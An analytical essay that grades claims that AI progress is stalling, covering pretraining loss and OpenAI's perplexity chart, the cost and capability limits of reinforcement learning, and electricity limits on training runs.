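Falcon is a better example. Its developers trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, so by *C* = 6*ND* it took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much as the small Llama 3. The Hoffmann formula predicts a clearly lower loss for Falcon (1.93) than for Llama (2.02). Llama nonetheless did better on standard tests, so Meta's better choice of text and other improvements outweighed Falcon's fivefold advantage in compute.

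That shows how much compute a better recipe can save, but testing whether more compute still helps requires keeping the recipe fixed. Meta also trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on a similar 15 trillion tokens, using almost nine times the compute of the small Llama 3. The larger model scored 82.0% on MMLU, and the small one scored 68.4%. More compute still improved results within the Llama 3 family, even though a small model from 2024 could beat a large one from 2023.

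Hooker was also one of 12 experts on the panel behind the third report of AI100, a Stanford project that assesses the state of AI every five years. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) describes the panel's findings, published on 10 November 2026. The panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years, but finds that developers are running short of new, high-quality data and that compute for leading models costs too much. It expects the next phase to rely on smarter algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning. The panel warned that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it.

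### OpenAI's perplexity chart

The same month, OpenAI published the most direct evidence so far on its own pretraining in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, where Jakub Pachocki proposes limits on development based partly on perplexity. The piece opens with a chart of log-perplexity for the company's base models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and a later internal model. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI measured them all on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it had held out of training.

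Pachocki's text gives approximate values for several points. Microsoft added one of its own after OpenAI allowed it to use the same test.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 |
| The OpenAI model that began to produce "groundbreaking" mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 |
| Models in which Pachocki expects further major abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 |

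In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz sees little difference on the chart between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. GPT-4.5 is the exception, with a score close to that of the much later GPT-5.5. Steady improvement resumed with GPT-5.3, and the score fell very far between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. Pachocki attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to AI systems doing some of the research.

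For almost three years OpenAI's main models improved little at prediction, and most of their progress came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. This supports the people who said in 2024 and 2025 that base models had stopped improving. But it does not show that OpenAI tried larger runs and gained nothing from them. The company seems to have used much of its progress to make models of similar quality cheaper to run. GPT-4 launched at $30 per million input tokens, 24 times the price of GPT-5. The one model that clearly improved in that period was the one OpenAI described as its largest.

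In the first report on Orion, OpenAI's employees were disappointed with its coding, yet its base model turned out to be unusually good at predicting OpenAI's code. Both can be true, because predicting the next token of a finished program is a different task from writing a program that works. At least part of the disappointment came from the difficulty of turning better prediction into useful work at an acceptable price.

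### Limits of the chart

Raschka takes the chart as confirmation that pretraining is not plateauing, but says he would like to see it with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. OpenAI plotted the models by date, so the chart shows when loss fell but not how much compute each improvement took, which is what the claim about bigger runs concerns.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the missing numbers. Under Kaplan's exponent, going from 0.91 to 0.76 with an unchanged recipe would take

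$$\left(\frac{0.91}{0.76}\right)^{1/0.05}\approx 37$$

times as much compute. If OpenAI used about 37 times GPT-4's compute to reach 0.76, pretraining returned what the old curve predicted. If it used five times as much, better methods did most of the work. If it used 500 times as much, returns were worse than predicted and the sceptics would have a good case, even though the chart would look the same.

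A training run with 37 times GPT-4's compute is at least possible. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. Each chip can perform about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at a common training precision. At 40% of that speed, the cluster would perform about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day and reach 37 times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 in about 100 days. OpenAI has not said how long it used the cluster or how it divided the time between pretraining and reinforcement learning, though its *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets" on both. Kaplan's exponent also comes from general web text and a formula in which loss has no floor, so it may be quite wrong for OpenAI's code.

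Using code as the test text also makes the result harder to interpret, because a developer can lower a model's loss on code by training it on more code, without making it better at much else. Bloomberg's sources said that Orion was trained on too little code. If OpenAI has since added more, some of the fall in loss in 2026 reflects a change in the mixture of training text. Raschka himself mentions the share of code as an unglamorous choice that may still bring gains.

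Another concern, which Mowshowitz notes, is that the chart does not correct for a change of tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token carries more information, and a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would score about 0.96 instead of 0.91. That would hide some real improvement in the flat stretch after GPT-4, but it could not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. Ord worries that the chart's shape is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, though he says OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data.

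No outsider has checked OpenAI's numbers. Microsoft's result shows that another company can run the test, but it gives no information about OpenAI's earlier models. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) accepts that the chart shows "remarkable acceleration" but warns that developers can manipulate perplexity. In its example, a very capable model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite perplexity. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, researchers at Google DeepMind also caution that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

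The link between a particular loss and an ability is only a correlation. Pachocki's team had posed open mathematics problems to its models for more than a year, and the breakthroughs began when the team switched to the model with a loss of 0.76. Mowshowitz believes the account but notes that almost everything about the models was improving at the same time, so lower loss may not have caused the jump.

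### One disappointing run or a failing method

The reporters in November 2024 had sources at three companies, all of which trained their models on much the same web text. A shared shortage of good text would explain why the companies ran into trouble together, and this is the best argument that the problem lay in the method.

But the three cases differed. The sources on Orion complained about weak coding and too little code to train on. Claude 3.5 Opus had improved, though not enough for its size and cost. The sources on Gemini reported slow improvement without a clear cause. If the scaling law had failed, loss curves would have bent away from their predictions, and nobody published one that did. Most of the comparisons were with hopes, prices or the jump to GPT-4, which had come from a much larger increase in compute.

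Later events also count against a permanent failure. OpenAI's base models improved quickly in 2026, and the company now sells a better model than GPT-4.5 for less. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a ninth and a quarter of GPT-4.5's prices. Prices do not reveal OpenAI's costs, but these make it hard to argue that better pretraining can only yield models too expensive to use.

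A defender of the 2024 reports could answer that OpenAI resumed progress only after years of research, so the 2024 recipe had stopped producing worthwhile gains. Sutskever's phrase "as we know it" and his forecast of an age of research are both consistent with this. Without compute figures, nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the gain in 2026 came from a better recipe and how much from a larger run. The reports were probably right about three models and how expensive they were to improve at the time. The people who extended the reports' conclusions to the method in general, and then to AI progress, had no evidence for either step.

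### Grading the three versions

| Test | Runs stopped growing (Ord, 2025) | Runs brought less than expected (press reports, 2024) | Pretraining cannot reach general intelligence (Sutskever, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named mechanism | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Paradigm scope | Met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Timing precision | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Deployment economics | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met |
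| Outcome by December 2026 | Plausible for OpenAI in 2025, probably over in 2026 | Plausible for the models of 2024, doubtful for the method | Open |

Ord explains why developers could expand reinforcement learning more cheaply than pretraining, but he does not show that this is why the larger runs stopped. He meets the test for scope because he confines the claim to next-token training and names the kinds of scaling that took over. He gives a rough period but no compute figure that would settle the claim. He also explains that longer answers raise the cost of every use, but he doesn't compare that cost with the value of the answers.

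The press reports cite a shortage of text as a cause but don't measure it. They are about particular models, though Bloomberg's article also raises doubts about the goal of general intelligence. It gives an expected release date for Orion and says that modest gains may not justify the cost, but it sets no level of performance or revenue for judging either claim.

Sutskever's argument about the supply of text is stronger than his argument that models learn worse than people do, because others can measure the first, while he offers no measure of the gap in learning. He accepts that scaling continues in reinforcement learning but doesn't make clear how far his doubts apply there. He also told Patel that AI companies could earn enormous revenue even if their methods stalled, but he didn't compare that revenue with their costs.

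Sutskever's forecast about another hundredfold increase comes closest to being checkable. If GPT-5.2's base model had a log-perplexity near GPT-4's 0.91, a hundredfold increase would lower it to about 0.72 on Kaplan's exponent. Pachocki says that abilities he calls "transformative" in mathematics and cybersecurity had already appeared below 0.8. If he is right about what caused them, Sutskever's forecast is probably wrong. But OpenAI's models also use reinforcement learning and long reasoning, so their success would not show that pretraining alone could have produced these abilities. Sutskever also has not said what he would accept as a transformation.

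## The claim that reinforcement learning is close to saturation

Between 2023 and late 2025, OpenAI's base models barely improved, and most of the progress in its products came from reinforcement learning (RL) and longer reasoning. If RL is also near its limit, that source of progress will soon run out. Some argue that RL will become too expensive to scale much further. Others argue that RL cannot teach a model anything its base model could not already do, however much a developer spends on it. The two arguments rest on different evidence, and either could be right even if the other is wrong.

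### OpenAI's two graphs

The argument about cost comes from Ord, who started from two graphs that OpenAI published in September 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model. Both plot o1's score on the AIME mathematics competition against compute on a logarithmic axis. In one graph, a hundredfold increase in the compute for RL training raised the score from about 33% to 66%. In the other, a hundredfold increase in the compute o1 used to answer raised it from about 20% to 80%.

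A hundredfold increase is two tenfold steps, so each step brought

$$\text{RL: }\frac{66-33}{2}=16.5\text{ points}\qquad\text{Inference: }\frac{80-20}{2}=30\text{ points}$$

Going from 20% to 80% therefore takes two tenfold increases in inference compute, or 100 times as much. With RL it takes 60/16.5 ≈ 3.6 tenfold increases, or about 4,300 times the compute. Ord reads the RL line as half as steep as the inference line, which gives four tenfold increases, or 10,000 times the compute. He says RL generally needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain. Ten times as much RL compute then gives about the same gain as three times as many reasoning tokens.

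Ord checked the rule against other OpenAI graphs. On another version of AIME, the RL training of o1 and its successor o3 together covered a 10,000-fold increase in compute, and the score rose from about 26% to 88%, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase. This is close to the rate in the first graph. OpenAI used about ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and o3 matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens, as the rule predicts. GPT-5 needed about a third of o3's tokens on tests of software repair and graduate-level science. That reduction would fit another tenfold increase in RL compute, but Ord inferred the increase from the rule, so the comparison cannot test the rule.

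Other results also support the inference slope. Scores for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, and for several OpenAI models on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, rose from about 20% to 80% with a hundredfold increase in inference compute, although some models level off earlier on some tests.

Ord then compared RL with pretraining. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times the pretraining compute of the one before. Two earlier studies estimated that matching such an increase through inference alone takes about 1,000 times the compute, or three tenfold steps. Doubling the number of steps for RL gives a millionfold increase in RL compute. A small error in the estimated slope would change this figure greatly. If the RL line is 55% as steep as the inference line, as the rounded scores from the o1 graphs imply, the required increase falls to about 280,000 times.

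### Why early RL was cheap

A poor rate of return matters little while the total is small. Let *r* be the compute for RL divided by the compute for pretraining. Multiplying RL by ten then multiplies total training compute by

$$\frac{1+10r}{1+r}$$

| RL compute relative to pretraining | Effect of ten times more RL on total training compute |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times |
| 3.75% | 1.33 times |
| 10% | 1.8 times |
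| 100% | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 9.2 times |

The 3.75% in the second row is Khatri and colleagues' figure for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early open reasoning model. Ord uses a starting point of about 1% to illustrate the step from o1 to o3. At that level, a developer gets the equivalent of three times as much reasoning for a 9% larger training bill, which is very good value for a company with many users.

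RL stops being a cheap way to improve models once it costs as much as pretraining. A chart xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had already reached that point. Ord thought in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not, but were probably close. From there, he calculated, one more GPT-sized jump would take a million times as much RL compute. That would mean replacing every chip in xAI's 200,000-chip data centre with five data centres of the same size, and running them on the entire world's electricity for five years.

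The more immediate effect is slower growth in RL compute. OpenAI released o3 seven months after announcing o1, with ten times the RL compute. Once RL accounts for most of a developer's training compute, it can grow only as fast as the total. If that total grows fourfold a year, the rate that Kim and colleagues estimate for pretraining, each tenfold increase in RL takes about 20 months.

Further RL could still be worth that price, because a developer pays for training once but for inference on every use. Suppose pretraining and RL each cost one unit. A tenfold increase in RL then costs another nine units. Tripling the amount of reasoning gives the same improvement but adds twice the model's original lifetime inference bill, so RL is cheaper if that original bill exceeds 4.5 units. A second tenfold increase in RL costs another 90 units, which raises the threshold to 45. Ord notes that leading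 developers already spend more on running models than on training them, but he doesn't say whether they spend that much more.

### One bit per answer

Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) proposes that RL is inefficient because the model receives so little information for each token it generates. In pretraining, the model receives the correct next token after every prediction. That token can carry up to 16 bits of information early in training and about 3 bits later, when the model can predict most of it. In RL with a pass-or-fail check, the model may generate 10,000 tokens before receiving a single result, right or wrong. That result carries at most one bit, and only when the model succeeds half the time. It carries 0.47 bits at a 10% success rate and 0.08 bits at 1%.

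RL at this length therefore gives the model at most 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than late pretraining. A long software task may take a million tokens, which widens the gap to a factor of 3 million.

Ord cautions that the figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that a checker giving partial credit could raise them. He also notes that a bit about whether a program works is worth more to a user than a bit about the wording of a careless online comment.

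His explanation also fits the slope less well than it first appears. If RL were 30,000 times less efficient at every scale, the line on OpenAI's o1 graph would move to the right without becoming flatter. The line would be flatter only if the inefficiency grew during training. That could happen as models move on to longer tasks, but the graph comes from one competition with problems of similar length.

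### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI answered the cost argument in February 2026, objecting that Ord had read slopes from a few points on graphs whose compute axis had no numbers. Ord's November paper partly addresses this objection by reproducing a later version of the o1 graphs with relative values on the compute axis, which confirm that each graph covers a factor of 100. The small number of points remains a problem, as does the fact that all the RL curves come from one company.

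Epoch's other objection is more serious because it concerns the future. The slope depends on the training method, and developers keep improving their methods. In Khatri's experiments, performance rose more than twice as steeply with an improved recipe as with GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm. Doubling the slope halves the number of tenfold increases in compute required for the same gain, so the total multiple falls to its square root. Ord's 10,000 would become 100, the same as for inference. Epoch acknowledges that Khatri's team used far less compute than OpenAI did for o1 and o3, so nobody outside the large companies knows whether the same improvement is available at that scale.

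Epoch also suspects that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient when it trained o1, because RL was then a tiny part of the training cost. Much of the work since then has gone into using RL in new fields, which would not show up on a mathematics graph. But Epoch agrees with Ord that when a model can already solve a task by thinking longer, doing so is often a better use of compute than more RL.

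### The sigmoid law

Ord assumes that his straight lines are the middle of an S-curve, like the one that Khatri and colleagues fitted to their own training runs. Their curve, called a sigmoid, has the formula

$$R = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+\left(C_{\text{mid}}/C\right)^{B}}$$

*R* is the pass rate after *C* units of RL compute, *R₀* is the starting pass rate, and *A* is the ceiling. *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain. *B* sets the steepness of the curve.

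For example, if *B* = 1, a model that starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 80% scores 50% at *C*<sub>mid</sub>, 74.5% at ten times that compute, and 79.4% at 100 times. The first tenfold increase adds almost 25 points and the second adds about 5. If *B* = 2, the model would reach 79.4% after the first increase, but its ceiling would still be 80%.

Khatri's team used over 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) on these experiments. In the largest run, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and predicted the pass rate up to 100,000. The results followed the prediction closely. The same procedure worked for a larger mixture-of-experts model, where they fitted the curve up to 16,000 GPU-hours and checked it up to 45,000. In both cases the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, which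 makes prediction easier.

Several changes raised the ceiling. In one comparison, doing the model's last calculation at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Larger batches of problems also helped, as did allowing answers of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, although longer answers slowed progress at first. The larger model had a much higher ceiling and passed the smaller model's final score with a sixth of the RL compute. Other choices, such as how to average the training signal across answers, mostly affected how fast the model approached its ceiling.

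Some methods that led at small budgets fell behind at large ones, so a developer who sees RL gains flatten may have a poor recipe. A better base model can also substitute for a good deal of RL. Ord assumes that pretraining has stalled, and his conclusion is weaker if that stall has ended.

### Finding the ceiling early

The sigmoid gives a reliable ceiling only when a run continues long enough for the curve to bend. The table compares the example above with a second curve that also starts at 20% but has a ceiling of 100% (*B* = 0.914, and a midpoint 1.75 times as high).

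| Compute, relative to the first curve's midpoint | Ceiling of 80% | Ceiling of 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| 0.5 | 40.0% | 39.3% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 74.5% | 86.5% |
| 100 | 79.4% | 98.1% |

Up to the midpoint, the curves differ by less than one percentage point, which is smaller than the ordinary noise in RL training. A researcher who stopped there could not tell whether the model would level off at 80% or go on to solve nearly every problem.

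*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses a log-linear law, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, because its experiments did not go far enough to determine the ceiling of a sigmoid. The log-linear law describes the middle of a sigmoid well, but it gives slopes that are too low and hard to predict at the two ends, where the curve is flatter.

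The October 2026 study *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* compared how well the two laws forecast. Its Berkeley authors trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and another on mathematics and code. They fitted both laws to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, nearly twice the compute. The two laws were often almost indistinguishable over those first steps. After that, the mathematics run stayed closer to the log-linear law's straight line, while the mixed run began to level off, so the log-linear law increasingly overestimated its scores. Forecasts were good for mathematics and for the average of all tests, but less reliable for coding and planning.

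So researchers can forecast the effect of about one doubling of RL compute on familiar problems, but Ord's argument concerns tenfold to millionfold increases. Anyone claiming that RL is about to saturate needs to know where the curve bends. In RL, a model learns from its own attempts, so its training data changes as it improves. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues against expecting scaling laws to hold for arbitrary RL tasks.

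### Ord's forecast a year later

Ord's forecast changed slightly as he revised his essay. In the October 2025 version, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, he wrote that ten times more RL might bring "another jump" in reasoning beyond GPT-5. In the November version, he wrote that 10 or 100 times more might bring "another jump or two". In both versions, he expected cheap RL scaling to end after that.

Developers' reports from 2026 show little sign of a plateau. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model whose scores rose log-linearly over many thousands of RL steps. Microsoft AI began RL with a base model that had never seen an example of written-out reasoning, and the finished model scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME. Meta reported log-linear gains in training scores for its Muse Spark model, according to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*.

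These results are evidence against the claim that RL has already saturated, but not against Ord's argument, because he assumed a log-linear climb. If each tenfold increase in training adds the same number of points, progress can be steady and still become unaffordable.

The evidence from OpenAI's models is harder to interpret because nobody outside the company can separate the effects of pretraining and RL. The models' abilities jumped in 2026, but the base models were improving again by then. Mowshowitz points out that the company's perplexity chart leaves out everything after pretraining, which he calls at least half the picture.

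RL has clearly become a larger part of developers' work. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), a Scale AI executive said that over half of the company's training work involved RL, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. Scale AI supplies training data to Google DeepMind and Meta. The figure is the company's estimate of its own business, and it measures projects, not compute.

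Ord was probably right that at least one more jump was coming. Whether it was the last one that developers could get from RL with little added total compute depends on how much compute the leading developers now use for RL relative to pretraining. A good test would compare successive models that a developer trained from the same base with 10 and 100 times as much RL. People could still disagree about the result, because Ord did not say how large an improvement counts as a jump.

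### A shortage of suitable tasks

RL may run short of suitable tasks before it runs short of compute. It needs tasks that a program can check, and Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that they must also be "grindable", meaning that a developer can run many attempts in parallel on identical copies of a simulator. Software tasks meet this condition because a thousand agents can each work on their own copy of a program. Online shopping doesn't, even though a completed order is easy to verify, because Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page.

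Developers can build imitation websites, but Patel says this takes a lot of labour. He thinks the labour required helps explain why models have improved more slowly at using ordinary computer programs than at coding, though he also mentions a shortage of visual training data.

The shortage would matter less if training on one kind of task improved performance on others. Ord suspects that RL makes models much better in the areas developers choose to train but helps little elsewhere. Scale AI's executive told Kantrowitz that some generalization happens but that it has "fundamental limitations". The Berkeley experiments are consistent with this. RL on mathematics always improved performance in mathematics, but its effects elsewhere were mixed. On many other tasks, the same training problems improved the performance of either a Qwen model or one of Google's Gemma models and worsened that of the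 other.

### Pass@k and the base model

The argument about a ceiling starts from a different measurement. A model's ordinary score tells us how often its single attempt is correct. Pass@*k* is the share of problems that it solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a problem on each try, then for that problem

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

and the benchmark score is the average over all problems. RL can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@*k*. Suppose a base model solves an easy problem 30% of the time and a hard one 2% of the time. After RL, it solves the easy one 90% of the time and the hard one only 0.1% of the time. Its average pass@1 has risen from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts, the base model almost always solves both problems, for a score of 99.7%, while the RL model usually misses the hard one and scores 61%.

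In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base and RL versions of several open models, mostly with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. They repeatedly found that the RL versions won when each model had one attempt at a problem, but that the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its RL version did.

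Lucky guesses could explain such a result, so the team read the reasoning behind answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. The base model had solved 25 very hard problems from one school mathematics set, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained correct reasoning. Lucky guesses are even less likely in programming, because a program has to pass every test.

They also found that, on one competition, the base model could solve nearly all the problems the RL model could. As one training run continued, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Six RL algorithms gave similar results. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL had made the models better at finding solutions they could already reach, but had narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Distillation, which trains a small model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, did widen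 that range.

The way RL works makes this plausible. The algorithm scores each attempt against the average for the same problem, so a model learns nothing from a problem if all 16 of its attempts fail. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, all 16 fail 98% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives this as the reason standard RL stays within the base model's range, because the problems that most require new reasoning produce no successes to reinforce. It looks for a solution in the choice and order of training problems.

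### Longer training and harder problems

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RL would change their result. The main reply is ProRL, a 2025 experiment by Mingjie Liu and others. According to Khatri and colleagues, Liu's team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours, with several measures to keep the training stable. Liu's team reported that the model found solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. The model was very small, but the result suggests that some earlier runs were too short or too narrow to find a general limit of RL.

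*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) offers a more direct test. It selected problems that a base model had not solved in 256 attempts and tried them again throughout RL training. A noticeable fraction became solvable, including some on a test separate from the training set. Pass@256 rose above the base model's level when training used only the hardest group of problems, but training on easier problems could lower it. The paper concludes that pass@256 usually falls because the model trains too long on problems it can already solve, and that this decline hides any new abilities in the average.

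Some problems that the base model fails in 256 attempts will seem to become solvable through luck alone. If the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time, and a second set of 256 attempts by the same unchanged model would solve the problem 23% of the time. The rise in pass@256 across whole benchmarks is better evidence because it does not depend on first selecting the problems the base model failed.

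The most varied results come from *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, which gave each model up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. Most often, RL raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, especially in mathematics, as Yue's team had found. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, the Qwen model trained on mathematics improved on both measures. Its success rate on a single attempt rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems it solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. Adding programming problems to the training set reversed the direction of the change on one coding test. RL therefore does not consistently widen or narrow the range of problems a model can solve in a fixed number of attempts.

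### What counts as a new ability

Even a clear rise in pass@1024 would not prove that a model had learned something new. The Berkeley paper shows mathematically that RL can raise or lower pass@*k* just by changing how often a model uses each strategy it already has. If a useful strategy is so rare that it never appears in 1,024 attempts, making it common will look like a new ability.

They also examined the strategies used on 240 questions, with 16 answers from each model. RL reduced the average number of different strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the RL model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming problem, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 RL answers used binary search, which is much faster. Sixteen answers are too few to show that the base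 model would never use a strategy, because one it uses 5% of the time is missing from a sample of 16 about 44% of the time.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. In a long chain of reasoning every step has to be right, so the chances multiply. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 100-step solution about once in 38,000 attempts:

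$$0.90^{100}\approx 0.000027\qquad\qquad 0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$$

If RL raises the model's reliability to 99% per step, the model succeeds at the task more than a third of the time without having learned any new kind of step. Before RL, it would almost certainly have failed all 256 attempts at the same task.

The ceiling claim is weaker as an argument about capability because, as Yue and colleagues themselves point out, the base model's limit depends on how many attempts it is allowed. With an astronomical number, even random typing would solve any problem. Their tests used problems with fairly short solutions, for which 1,024 attempts come close to exhausting what the base model can do. On a task that takes hours of work and thousands of correct decisions, the base model's theoretical ability to succeed has no practical value. Epoch AI reports that RL has enabled models to solve many such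 tasks that no amount of extra thinking could solve before.

A weaker but more convincing version of the claim is that the quality of the base model strongly affects how much RL can achieve. Khatri's larger model had a higher ceiling, and Pachocki says OpenAI's breakthroughs in mathematics began when the company switched to a better base model. On this view, RL's limit rises whenever pretraining improves, so RL would stall permanently only if pretraining did too.

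*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the field, calls the debate "fundamental and unresolved". It adds that contamination (test questions leaking into the training text) makes the results harder to trust.

### Grading the two claims

| Test | Further RL will soon cost too much (Ord, 2025) | RL stays within the base model's abilities (Yue and colleagues, 2025) |
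|---|---|---|
| Named mechanism | Met | Partly met |
| Paradigm scope | Partly met | Met |
| Timing precision | Partly met | Not met |
| Deployment economics | Partly met | Not met |
| Outcome by December 2026 | Open: more progress came, but RL's share of it is unknown | Holds on many tests of small models, fails as a general rule |

Anyone with a developer's records could test Ord's mechanism by measuring the slope and the point at which RL costs as much as pretraining. He mostly confines his conclusion to RL and says that inference can still grow. But he ends by suggesting that developers may be losing the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. That broader claim would also require pretraining to remain stalled and RL methods to stop improving. He gives amounts of compute but no date. He compares the cost of RL with the cost of longer reasoning, which recurs with every use,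 but doesn't consider what customers would pay for the results.

Yue and colleagues measured the limit carefully but only suggest possible causes, such as poor exploration of unlikely solutions. They do well on scope because they write about "current" methods and name longer training, interaction over several turns and distillation as possible ways past the limit. They set no date and did not consider costs because they were reporting an experiment, not forecasting a stall. People who cite the paper as proof that RL can never create new abilities drop the word "current" and would need a separate argument to pass the scope test.

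## The claim that electricity will stop scaling

Larger training runs and heavier use both need more chips, which need a steady supply of electricity. In April 2025 Epoch AI forecast that companies building AI supercomputers could probably get enough chips and capital to keep growing until 2030, but might not get enough power. According to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, the leading machine in June 2030 would contain 2 million AI chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts if the growth trend held.

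A shortage of electricity could hold developers back in several ways. A site may not have enough power for the largest training run, or may wait years for a grid connection. A country may not generate enough for all its data centres. Residents and politicians may also refuse to have them. A developer who solves one of these problems may still be held back by another.

### From a training run to megawatts

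The power that a training run needs follows from its compute:

$$P=\frac{C}{u\,T\,e}\times k$$

*P* is the power of the whole site in watts, *C* is the training compute in FLOP, and *T* is the length of the run in seconds. Utilization, *u*, is the share of the chips' top speed that the run achieves. It is usually well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data. The chips' efficiency, *e*, is their top speed in FLOP per second for each watt that the computing hardware draws. The overhead, *k*, covers cooling and electrical losses.

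The largest AI data centre is the one in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon runs for Anthropic. Its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which is more than the 800 MW or so that the city of San Diego draws on average. Epoch also estimates that the site has the computing power of 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips and cost $35 billion. One H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a common training precision, so the site's efficiency is

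$$e=\frac{7\times10^{5}\times10^{15}}{1.037\times10^{9}}\approx 6.8\times10^{11}\ \text{FLOP per second per watt}$$

At 40% utilization, a run that used the whole site for 100 days would reach 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is about five times Epoch's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, the largest known training run, and over 100 times its estimate for GPT-4. Epoch usually assumes an overhead factor of 1.2 for a company like Amazon, which brings the site's total power draw to about 1.24 GW.

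These figures are approximate. Epoch says about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and efficiency varies from site to site. Colossus 2, xAI's largest data centre, ranks second at 946 MW. Epoch puts its planned size at 1,531 MW, and *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put its planned computing power at 1.4 million H100 equivalents. If both estimates describe the same build-out, Colossus 2 will need about a quarter less power than New Carlisle for the same run.

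The same formula shows how much a forecast for 2030 depends on its assumptions. The table starts with a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, almost 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above it. The second row adds the assumption that chips' performance per watt keeps improving by 28% a year, as it did from 2010 to 2024.

| Assumption | Power for 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
|---|---|
| New Carlisle's hardware, 100 days | 103 GW |
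| Four more years of improvement in chips | 38 GW |
| A run of 300 days | 13 GW |
| Arithmetic at lower precision and twice the speed | 6 GW |

Developers can't keep lengthening their runs, though, because better chips and methods would become available before a very long run had finished.

### Power at one site

Epoch's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible by 2030. Such a run would be about as large a step up from the models of 2024 as GPT-4 was from GPT-2. Epoch thought power was the constraint most likely to limit scaling first. The Decoder gives the study's ranges for 2030 as 1 to 5 GW for a run with a local power supply and 2 to 45 GW for a run spread across several regions.

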